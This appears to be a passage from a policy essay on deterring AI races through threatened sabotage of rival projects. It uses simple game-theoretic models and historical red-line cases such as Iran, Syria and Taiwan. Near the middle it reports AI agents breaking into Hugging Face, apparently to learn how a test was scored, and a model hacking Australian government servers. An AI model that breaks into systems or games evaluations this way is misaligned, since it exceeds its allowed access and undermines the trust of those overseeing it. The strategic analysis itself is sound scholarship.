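The same model can be used to test the objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. A loses 40 by stopping at 60 when it could have reached 100. If A would also lose 40 from sabotage, it ends up with 60 either way. If it would lose less than 40, A does better to race, and a line at 60 won't deter it, however clear B makes the line.

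The same calculation limits how vague B can be. If sabotage costs A an amount L, then A stops only when

w < L − 40

If sabotage would make A lose 60, the trigger can lie up to 20 levels either side of 60. A loss of 50 allows only 10 levels either side, and a loss of 40 allows no vagueness. B therefore needs to know how much sabotage would hurt A before it decides how vague to be, and A has good reason to play down the damage. Moving the line earlier doesn't solve this, because a precise trigger at 40 requires A to give up 60 and so works only if A would lose more than 60 from sabotage.

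Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can attack more than once. They doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a determined response. If one attack lowers A's payoff from racing by 30, to 70, A still does better by racing than by stopping, which brings 60. If A expects a second attack of the same size, racing brings only 40, and A stops. A's decision then depends on whether it believes that B would attack again if the first attack failed.

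Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the cost of protecting datacenters to slow a racing state down. But A would pay for protection only if it expected to save more than it spent. Suppose that spending 10 cuts the damage from sabotage from 60 to 25. Racing then brings A 100 − 25 − 10 = 65, instead of 100 − 60 = 40 without protection. Stopping brings 60, so A now races when it would otherwise have stopped. The need for protection can therefore slow a race without preventing it.

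A threat is more likely to change what A does if it covers only the most dangerous methods. Suppose A stays at 60 if it stops, while a recursion would take it to 100. Sabotage would set A back by 30, to 70, which is still better than stopping, so the threat is too weak to make A halt. But suppose slower methods, with people still directing the research, would take A to 75, and B promises not to sabotage those. A then chooses the slower methods, because 75 is better than the 70 it would have after a sabotaged recursion.

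That works only if A believes the promise. If A thinks there is an even chance that B would sabotage the slower research as well, that research is worth 75 − 15 = 60, and A goes back to the recursion. B therefore has to be clear about which research it will leave alone, though it can be vague about how far a recursion may go before it acts.

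## How could an unclear line lead to escalation?

A vague threat of sabotage could also lead two governments into a conflict that neither wants. One of them might cross a line it did not know about, or attack too early because its intelligence was poor. A state that feared sabotage might hide its project or rush it, which could alarm its rival further. And a government might mistake an ordinary fault, or a break-in by an AI agent acting on its own, for an attack by its rival.

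### Crossing a line without knowing it

Suppose State B's leaders have privately decided that they cannot accept a rival's AI choosing its own research problems. State A's leading laboratory gives its AI this ability as a routine improvement to its tools, and A's government may not hear about it. B's analysts find out, and B secretly corrupts one of the laboratory's training runs. When engineers find the tampering, A's leaders can think of nothing they did to provoke it. They may decide that B wants to cripple their AI industry, or that B is preparing for war, since a state planning an attack might well start by disabling its enemy's AI.

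A responds by cutting the power to one of B's datacenters. A's leaders consider this a measured reply, but B's leaders think A has answered a warning with an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its project and ignored pressure like B's warning would confirm its "belligerent intentions", and B could easily interpret A's response that way. B then moves up the escalation ladder, and each government sincerely believes that the other started the conflict.

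B also has to guess where A's line for retaliation lies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state frightened by a rival's superintelligence project might expect to keep a limited attack from growing into full-scale war, because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They add that cyber and conventional weapons might make an attack more likely, since the attacker would expect a milder response. That expectation could be badly wrong. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review deliberately left it unclear which non-nuclear attacks might bring a nuclear response, and Hu Xijin wanted China to treat a strike on its datacenters as a declaration of war. Like A, B could therefore cross the other state's line without knowing it.

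### Striking too early

Suppose B reviews A's project at regular intervals, and each time decides whether to sabotage it now or wait for the next review. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, q the chance that A would otherwise cross B's danger point before the next review, D the damage to B if that happens, and R the expected cost of A's retaliation. Sabotage pays if

s × q × D > R

With D = 100, R = 10 and sabotage certain to work, the tipping chance is 10%. If sabotage works only half the time, it is 20%. In the first case, B would attack at q = 11%, even though it believes there is an 89% chance that A will not cross the danger point before the next review. Leaders who are not reckless could therefore launch an attack they think is probably unnecessary.

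This makes the false alarms described earlier more dangerous. In that example, only 32% of the alarms were right. If B uses that figure as its estimate of q, and its sabotage is sure to work, it will act on every alarm, even though about two in three are false. It would also act on alarms under the vaguer line, where only 19% were right.

The tipping chance depends on the kind of sabotage. The next figures are invented, but they put the acts in a plausible order.

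| Act by B | Chance of success | Expected cost of retaliation | Tipping chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering with a training run | 20% | 1 | 5% |
| Cyberattack on a datacenter's power supply | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| Missile strike on a datacenter | 90% | 60 | 67% |

A government will try mild sabotage on much weaker evidence than it would need for severe sabotage, even though mild sabotage is less likely to work. The escalation ladder therefore makes the first act of sabotage less destructive but also more likely to come early, which is a problem if the target doesn't see it as mild.

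States are less tempted to attack prematurely if they doubt that sabotage works, though critics usually cite this doubt as a weakness of MAIM. Abecassis of MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotaging an AI project averted only 11% of the damage, the tipping chance at R = 10 would be 91%.

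B's decision to attack also depends on how often it can review A's progress. If A has a 3% chance of crossing the danger point each month, the chance that it crosses before B's next review is 3% with monthly reviews, about 9% with quarterly reviews and about 17% with half-yearly reviews. If B attacks whenever that chance exceeds 10%, it can wait if it has good monthly intelligence, but it attacks at once if it can review A's progress only twice a year.

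The condition assumes that B can do nothing once A has crossed. If late sabotage would still work half the time, B would lose 10 to retaliation and an average of 50 to damage after a crossing, so attacking early would be better only if 60q > 10, or q is above about 17%. A slow intelligence recursion would therefore reduce the pressure to attack early by leaving time for late sabotage. Mazarr fears the opposite case, in which a state reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks and can then prevent the attack.

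Governments sometimes come close to using force on the basis of false intelligence. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Four sources told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship (Slashdot, 2026, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*). Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). CNN revealed the episode that September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

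The reports describe a plan to stop one ship, though some headlines said this had almost started a war. Nobody knows how China would have responded. The episode is relevant because officials attributed threatening conduct to a Chinese vessel on false evidence and prepared to use force, although it involved neither sabotage nor an accident mistaken for an attack. They caught the mistake, but they could presumably check a claim about a ship's cargo against other sources. They would have fewer ways to check how much of a Chinese laboratory's research ran without people.

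### Hiding, hardening and speeding up

A state that expects sabotage has reason to protect its project, and its rival may see the protection as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified datacenters could cause alarm. They suggest formal understandings not to build such datacenters, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

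An unclear line makes fortification harder to interpret. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is bent on dominance, and that such a state would be 90% likely to fortify its datacenters. If the line is clear, a peaceful A can stay behind it and has little need for fortifications, so say the chance that it builds them is 2%. Construction then tells B that A is probably bent on dominance:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.018) ≈ 83%

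If the line is unclear, a peaceful A might fortify because it does not know what is safe. If the chance of that rises to 30%, the same construction site implies only a 25% chance that A seeks dominance. Hardening would be strong evidence of hostile intent, as Hendrycks and Khoja treat it, only if cautious states had another way to feel safe.

B might attack even if A was probably only defending itself. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground datacenter could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it throughout construction. B would know that an attack would be less likely to succeed once the site was finished, so it would have reason to act before then.

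A might instead try to hide its research by moving it to less conspicuous sites and restricting what employees can say. B could then check the project reliably less often. In the earlier calculation, going from monthly to half-yearly reviews raised the chance of A crossing the line unseen from 3% to 17%, even though A's research had become no more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to keep secret. If they are right, hiding could make B more suspicious while B could still find the project.

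Speeding up can also bring on the attack that A fears. Say A has an 8% chance of crossing the danger point in the next three months, and B will attack if that chance reaches 10%. A doesn't know either figure. Fearing that B is about to strike, A cuts back on safety testing and automates the next stage of its research early. This raises the chance to 12%, and B attacks. If A had known it was below B's threshold, it would have had no need to hurry for its own protection, though it might still have hurried to win the race.

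### Faults and stray agents mistaken for sabotage

Training a large AI model can go wrong by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage for saboteurs, because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". Their examples of sabotage include making chips fail more often and interfering with the software that deals with faulty chips. But because such sabotage can look like an ordinary failure, a state could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

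Suppose a laboratory normally has 20 unexplained failures a year, and its government believes that a rival is secretly causing another five. Each failure then seems to have a 5 in 25 (20%) chance of being sabotage. Even if the rival has done nothing, officials will suspect it after each failure. If gw is right that OpenAI had two years of trouble with pretraining, American officials who were expecting Chinese sabotage might have been tempted to blame it for the trouble.

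A clear line would help A judge whether B had attacked, because A could compare its research with it. If A's work was well short of anything B had threatened to sabotage, an accidental fault would be more likely than an attack. If the line is unclear, A cannot rule out that it has provoked B. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a real attack. That would help A understand a correctly identified attack, but it would also make A quicker to blame B for an accidental fault.

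Abecassis doubts sabotage would stay hidden for long, since developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from both sabotage and faults. But engineers who see performance drop may still not know why.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes cases of failing to recognize a foreign attack and of blaming the wrong country. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own citizens. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and the United States sent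 a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iraq was easy to suspect at that moment, and any state that had publicly threatened sabotage would likewise be easy to suspect after a datacenter failed.

AI agents can also break into systems without any government having sent them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a test was scored. In September 2026, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026) argues that the incident raised the prospect of hostile acts "without a political decision behind them".

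Australia is an American ally, but if the same model had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese investigators would have found an American company's software running commands on their research computers. That is roughly what they would expect an American maiming attack to look like. Washington would truthfully deny ordering the break-in, but it would also deny a covert attack it had ordered. The company might not yet know what its agent had done. If the laboratory had recently automated another part of its research, Chinese officials might well conclude that the timing was deliberate.

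A government could also exploit this confusion by carrying out real sabotage and blaming it on a stray agent. The more often agents break into systems by themselves, the more plausible that excuse becomes.

### Formal models of pre-emption and attribution

Game theorists have modelled several of these problems, but mostly without asking what happens when a state does not know its rival's trigger. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts by treating the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting against the other, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Cooperation brings the most economic growth in Root's model, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

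Root then adds possible AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. A final version includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which could give the two countries a reason to cooperate. Root does not list an uncertain trigger as a factor. Such a trigger would make no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each side sabotages the other regardless of any line.

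Katzke and Futerman think the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect their rival to race. If sabotage works the same way, an unclear line matters a great deal. Say that each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage, while a state that sabotages a restrained rival gets 3 and leaves the rival with 0. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

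4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

or when p is above two in three. A government that doesn't know what would provoke its rival will find it harder to be that confident.

#### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the decision to deploy AGI. There are two identical, risk-neutral players, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, K the cost to each player of a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

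deploying first: πV − (1 − π)K − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)K

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two payoffs. With π = 80%, I = 8 and K = 100, going first beats going second when V exceeds 10, but its expected payoff is positive only when V exceeds 35. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". At V = 20, for example, a state expects to lose 12 by deploying and 20 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe widens the region to between 10 and 60 without making either state more careful.

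The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 12. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. An earlier RAND report models the choice of whether to accelerate in the first place and, according to Tan, finds that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first.

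Tan's payoffs include neither sabotage nor an uncertain trigger, but sabotage can be added as a penalty. A penalty of 20 that fell only on the state that deployed would raise from 10 to 35 the point at which that state starts to race. For a similar reason, Tan recommends making developers liable for unsafe AGI. But if the line were so unclear that a state expected the same penalty whether it deployed or waited, the penalty would cancel out, as the catastrophe does, and the state would start to race at 10 again.

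The incentive to deploy first grows if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. A government that puts the chance of safe AGI at 80% for itself and 70% for its rival gains a further 10 from going first, because it believes that doing so lowers everyone's risk. This gain exceeds the cost of deployment, so the government would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

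#### Who gets the blame?

Baliga and colleagues consider several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker can strike at a time. The defender sees an imperfect signal, which may miss an attack, point to the wrong attacker or suggest an attack when there was none, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Suppose the defender gains 0.4 whenever it retaliates, but also loses 1 if it hits an innocent state. It will then retaliate only if it is at least 60% sure of its suspect.

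In MAIM, the defender is the state whose AI project has failed. Suppose officials in state A think there is a 65% chance that state B was responsible, a 20% chance that a third country was, and a 15% chance that the cause was a fault. They retaliate against B. Now suppose the third country doubles its attacks on AI projects. The odds become 65 to 40 to 15, the chance that B was responsible falls to 54%, and A does not retaliate. B is therefore less likely to be punished for sabotaging A. Baliga and colleagues show that, in general, when one attacker in their model becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more. Some attackers also deliberately make it harder to tell who was responsible. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

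Better intelligence strengthens deterrence in this model too when it reduces false alarms, but it can weaken deterrence when it detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify.

The model also suggests that a defender should sometimes commit to retaliating less when the evidence is ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three researchers, had similarly recommended aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. A government that followed this advice would be much less likely to start a conflict over a broken training run, though a saboteur who hid well enough would go unpunished.

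The attackers in this model are somewhat uncertain about the response because they don't know exactly how much the defender values retaliation, but they know what counts as an attack. Under MAIM, a state may not know which of its own research projects its rival will treat as an attack.

### What happened in tabletop exercises

In the two exercises that Abecassis describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, mutual covert sabotage escalated less than one would expect from these routes. Abecassis calls the resulting slower race stable, and had not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even military strikes halt AI development.

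This is some evidence that a first act of sabotage need not lead to war, though players in an exercise don't face the real consequences of retaliation. RAND's exercises on AGI crises add little evidence on this point, because their participants play only American officials and have no rival team whose actions they could misread.

### Do the dangers come from the race itself?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that premature attacks, like poor visibility, are a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would make such attacks less likely by replacing "unstructured preemption" with agreed steps, discussions of red lines and, eventually, verification.

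They are largely right about early attacks, because a frightened government could attack a datacenter without any doctrine telling it to. Katzke and Futerman described this danger in December 2024, three months before MAIM was named. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also list preventive war among the risks of racing, and think it especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

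The reply is weaker as a defence of an unclear line, because the same race could happen with a clearer line. A would then be less likely to provoke B by accident, and could more easily conclude that a fault wasn't sabotage. B might still attack early on bad intelligence, and either state might still rush to win. Abecassis notes that deep uncertainty could make governments more careful or encourage them to assume the worst. Which of these happens depends on both the race and how much each government knows about what the other will tolerate.

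### Can covert sabotage carry a warning?

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states use gradually stronger sabotage to express their growing discomfort. On this view, an early, mild attack could prevent a worse one, because A would learn where B's line was before the stakes became too high. This works only if A realises that the damage was deliberate, knows who caused it, understands which research provoked it, and believes that stopping this research will end the attacks.

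Covert sabotage may fail at the first of these. If A's laboratory has 20 ordinary failures a year and B causes one more, the chance that any given failure is B's warning is 1 in 21, or about 5%. If B caused ten instead, A would probably notice that something was wrong, because 30 or more failures would happen by chance in only about one year in 50. But ten ruined training runs are no longer a mild warning, and A still wouldn't know who was responsible or what it should stop doing.

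The Stuxnet worm, for example, was so well hidden that the Iranians didn't know for over a year that they were under attack, and European security researchers eventually found it, as Baliga and colleagues recount. While the worm stayed secret, it could slow Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran's leaders couldn't learn from it what their enemies would tolerate.

| What B does | Does A know it was deliberate? | Does A know who did it? | Does A know what to stop? |
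|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its tampering | Probably not | No | No |
| Attacks visibly but says nothing | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps, from the timing |
| Attacks and explains itself to A in private | Yes | Yes, if A believes the message | Yes |
| Attacks and explains itself in public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a visible attack may be hard to interpret if sabotage has become routine, as it did in the tabletop exercises. A would have to work out that this month's attack was a response to A crossing a line, although last month's was not.

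A private explanation is the most promising way to combine secrecy with a clear message. B's intelligence chief could call A's, describe details of the damage that only the saboteur would know, and name the research that prompted it. Because the public would hear nothing, A's leaders could back down without humiliation. But the call would reveal that B had access to A's systems, and A would then try to cut off that access. B might therefore prefer to stay silent and save its access for an emergency.

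If B is willing to name the research that worries it, though, it could usually do so before damaging anything. A would then learn where the line is from the warning, and sabotage would add only proof that B is able and willing to act. That proof may be useful if A doubts the threat.

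## What happened with earlier unclear red lines?

No government is known to have enforced a red line against AI research, so the closest evidence comes from older disputes. In the four cases below, the United States or Israel threatened or seriously considered force and left at least part of the threat vague. Iran has two rows because the United States and Israel drew different red lines.

| Case | What the threatening state wanted to stop | How clear the line was | Crossed? | What followed |
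|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (Israel's line, 2012) | Enough 20% uranium for one bomb | Fairly precise | Yes, by 2022 | Sabotage, then airstrikes in June 2025 |
| Iran (American line) | A nuclear weapon | Clear about a finished weapon, vague about the steps before it | No known weapon | Airstrikes in June 2025, war from February 2026 |
| China, 1963–64 | A Chinese bomb | Washington never announced one | China tested a bomb in October 1964 | No attack |
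| Taiwan, since 1979 | A Chinese takeover by force | Clear about invasion, vague about the response | Not by invasion | Military pressure short of war |
| Syria, 2012–13 | Use of chemical weapons | Fairly clear, except about scale and response | Yes | No attack at the time; Syria gave up its declared stocks |

### Iran's nuclear programme

In Iran, as in AI research, the dangerous capability developed gradually. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that centrifuges concentrate. Most power reactors need between 3% and 5%, and a bomb needs around 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Most of the work of reaching bomb-grade uranium is done in the early stages of enrichment. The following figures come from a standard formula and assume that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.

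| Purity reached | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 97% |

President Barack Obama and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew their lines at different points in this process. Hymans and Gratias describe Obama's line as "no Iranian nuclear weapon" and Netanyahu's as "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". They trace the difference to the "significant quantity", which the UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), uses as a measure of how much material someone could make a bomb from. Netanyahu's position was based on the assumption that a state with that much highly enriched uranium practically had a bomb already. Obama's took into account the further work of building one.

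Obama said little about the steps leading up to a weapon when he drew his red line. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) complained that American officials had named only enrichment above 90% as a decisive indicator, which gave the impression that they might tolerate work on designing or testing a warhead. Officials were equally vague about their response, saying only that "all options are on the table".

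Netanyahu's red line was more exact. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, recounts that he drew it on a chart at the United Nations in September 2012. Analysts took it to mean about 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran kept making 20% uranium but converted part of it into material for reactor fuel, and its stock of gas stayed below that amount until an interim agreement in November 2013. Over the same period, Iran increased its installed centrifuges from roughly 11,000 to 19,000. Iran may have had its own reasons for the conversion. If Netanyahu's line did restrain Iran, it limited the stockpile but did not stop Iran from becoming able to cross the line much faster.

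#### Sabotage and its effects

By then the Stuxnet worm had already sabotaged the programme. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the motors that spin the centrifuges, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Stuxnet may have slowed the programme's expansion, but Iran still produced low-enriched uranium faster in 2010 than in 2009.

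In *Our Own Worst Enemy*, Disney warned that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations could harden Tehran's position and even produce a consensus for acquiring nuclear weapons. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60%, higher than ever before, which supports the warning that sabotage could harden its position. Iran was also bargaining over American sanctions at the time, so anger at the sabotage was probably not its only motive.

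The 2015 nuclear agreement had set a much more exact enrichment limit of 3.67%, which inspectors could check. Iran began to exceed it in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew from the agreement. American officials then went back to general warnings. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes President Joe Biden's promise that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch", and his envoy's warning about advances that came "too close for comfort". Tehran could not tell from either phrase whether enriching to 60% was too close. By 2022 Iran had more than enough material to cross Netanyahu's old line, but Israel had not openly bombed its enrichment plants.

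Twelve years after Carnegie's complaint, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* (August 2024) still urged American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a red line.

#### The strikes of June 2025

The United States and Israel disagreed about how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. Noronha quotes American intelligence as saying in July 2024 that Iran had taken steps that "better position" it to produce a nuclear device "if it chooses to do so". In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon and might have one within months.

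The two governments disagreed partly about the evidence, but they were also measuring different things. One was looking at how soon Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and the other at how soon it could build a bomb that a missile could carry. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of 60% uranium before the strikes, in theory enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran could have enriched enough of this for one bomb within weeks, but building one that a missile could carry would have taken far longer, up to three years by one reported American estimate.

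The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and said on 13 June that it was day 61. At least for Trump, the trigger seems to have been partly this deadline, which nobody could have discovered by measuring uranium.

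Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years, so the level of enrichment cannot explain the timing of the attack by itself. Iran's defences had also weakened. Israel had destroyed much of its air defence system in October 2024 and badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran relied on to threaten retaliation. In the earlier condition for striking first, s × q × D > R, these losses raise the chance of success (s) and lower the harm from retaliation (R). Suppose D stays at 100. If s rises from 50% to 80% and R falls from 10 to 5, the tipping chance (q) falls from 20% to about 6%. A state whose defences weaken can therefore provoke an attack without advancing its programme, and so could an AI laboratory if a rival found a better way to sabotage it.

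#### Since the strikes

The bombing left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Stephen N R found no verified evidence that Iran had used their absence to move closer to a bomb, but nobody could confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

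The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump had claimed that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but a few days before the new attack he told Congress that Iran had restarted it. American officials also gave other reasons for the war, including regime change, so the war is a poor test of any nuclear red line. Iran attacked American allies in the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record.

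By late 2026 the red line was no clearer. *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reported Trump saying that American forces "might have to go after" a deeply buried site near Natanz that they had not struck in either campaign. On 27 November Trump linked the threat to Iran rebuilding its programme, according to i24NEWS's *Trump warns the US would hit Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). "Rebuilding" could mean clearing a tunnel, installing one centrifuge or enriching uranium again.

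Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded in November that Iran let the inspectors back in. Iran's deputy foreign minister refused access to the damaged sites until the war permanently ended, and suggested that the requests might be a way to find out how well American weapons had worked. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might even enrich to 90%, for propulsion. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reports that on 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna argued that no binding agreement limits enrichment to 3%.

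#### How far does the comparison go?

Hendrycks and Khoja made their comparison with Iran in September 2025, between the two bombing campaigns. The case supports their claim that a frightened state may attack before a rival has the weapon it fears. Over more than fifteen years, the attackers also moved roughly up an escalation ladder, from spying to hidden sabotage to airstrikes.

There is less support for the claim that such threats deter. Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.5% to 60% while its enemies were threatening and sabotaging it. Fear may have kept it from taking the last step to a weapon, but Israel and the United States bombed it anyway. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line, and that they reflected the same preference for tangible indicators that led Cold War analysts to neglect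 Soviet goals. The aims of Iran's leaders mattered more than the enrichment percentage but were harder to argue about.

The largest difference is that Iran could not retaliate in kind. It had no nuclear weapons and could not disable the American or Israeli nuclear programme, so the vulnerability was never mutual. It retaliated against bases, neighbouring states and shipping instead, which corresponds to the "broader hostilities" at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder. China could attack American datacenters and also has a nuclear arsenal. The United States would therefore risk much more by attacking China than it did by attacking Iran, and would have more reason to hesitate.

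Israel and the United States disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb, even though inspectors were measuring the amount and enrichment level of its uranium for most of the period before June 2025. AI rivals would not have comparable measurements to rely on.

### China's first bomb, 1963–64

President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb, and American officials studied airstrikes, covert sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan to prevent one. During the 1963 test-ban talks, Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader about stopping China, but the Soviet leader gave no encouragement. The United States never told China which step would bring an attack.

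Officials found a strike less appealing as they studied it more closely. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a weapon than launch an unprovoked attack, though they would consider striking its nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

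American intelligence had seen the test site but misjudged the timing. Analysts wrote in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because they thought China did not yet have enough plutonium, but the bomb used uranium.

The episode counts against the assumption that a state with the motive and means for sabotage will carry it out. It also shows a benefit of silence, because Johnson could change course without breaking a public promise. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that one Chinese bomb left American nuclear forces intact, whereas a rival's superintelligence might not. But American officials judged the Chinese bomb tolerable only after studying it for more than a year, and an intelligence recursion might not give them that much time.

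### Taiwan

The United States has had no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan since 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 treats any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of "grave concern", without promising to send troops. Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and officials insisted each time that policy had not changed.

The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan, so that China cannot assume it would stay out of a war and Taiwan's leaders cannot count on its help if they provoke one by declaring independence. China has not invaded, but it has many reasons not to besides American policy, including Taiwan's own defences and the difficulty of landing an army across about 130 km of sea.

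Taiwan is weaker evidence for MAIM than it first appears. A Chinese invasion would be unmistakable, so only the American response is uncertain. Under MAIM, at least in its early stages, both the forbidden act and the response would be uncertain.

The line is also less clear for smaller moves. Chinese aircraft have routinely crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait since August 2022, a boundary they had mostly respected before. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2018) thinks planners should look beyond the usual scenarios of invasion, blockade and bombing to the possibility that China might seize only an outlying island, such as Kinmen, Mazu or Itu Aba, and leave Washington to decide whether that was worth a war.

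### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2012 Obama said that his red line in Syria's civil war was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his calculations. Robinson and colleagues describe this statement as a threat to retaliate if Syria ever used such weapons against the rebels. Many people understood it that way, but "a whole bunch" did not clearly cover small attacks, and Obama had not said what he would do if Syria crossed the line.

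Syria's government began with small chemical attacks. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the government had used chemical weapons several times, killing 100 to 150 people, and responded by promising the rebels more help. On 21 August an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Obama prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval, which it looked unlikely to give. Before Congress could decide, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical arsenal.

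International teams had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by mid-2014. The threat of force probably helped bring this about, although people often cite the case as proof that an unenforced line is worthless. The removal was not a full success, because Syria used sarin again in April 2017. It was also unclear whether Obama was willing to enforce the line, although the forbidden act was clear. The same doubt would remain under MAIM even if every government agreed on the meaning of "intelligence recursion".

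### How states advance around a red line

Altman compares three ways to get a rich man's wallet. A robber can shoot him and take it, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. The third is like a fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without permission and hopes that its adversary will give way rather than escalate. A fait accompli can work without a believable threat, as long as the adversary would rather not start a fight.

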